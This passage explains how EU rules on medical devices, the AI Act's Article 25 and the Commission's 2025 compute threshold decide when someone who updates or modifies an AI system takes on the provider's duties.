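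Medical devices must also meet the EU's separate Medical Device Regulation, under which an update may count as a significant change and need its own assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the paperwork and cost often lead makers to sell devices whose models never change. The reform would introduce change control plans like the American ones, but these would help only with changes a maker can foresee when it applies, and makers of the most novel systems often can't foresee much. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document on how to adopt such plans, so other countries may introduce similar rules.

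Under Article 25 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, anyone other than the original provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes what the system is for.

If the maker of a diagnostic system foresaw and documented that hospitals would refit it to their own patients, a hospital that does so has a good case that it hasn't substantially changed the system. Otherwise, the hospital may be responsible for a new conformity assessment, which few hospitals could carry out. Gaps in the maker's documentation at release can therefore leave users unable to adapt a device, even if it has all the right sensors and a model that is easy to refit.

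The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, such as large language models, use computing power as a guide to when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. The modification must take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less, so a company can weaken a model's safety training without becoming a provider by this measure.
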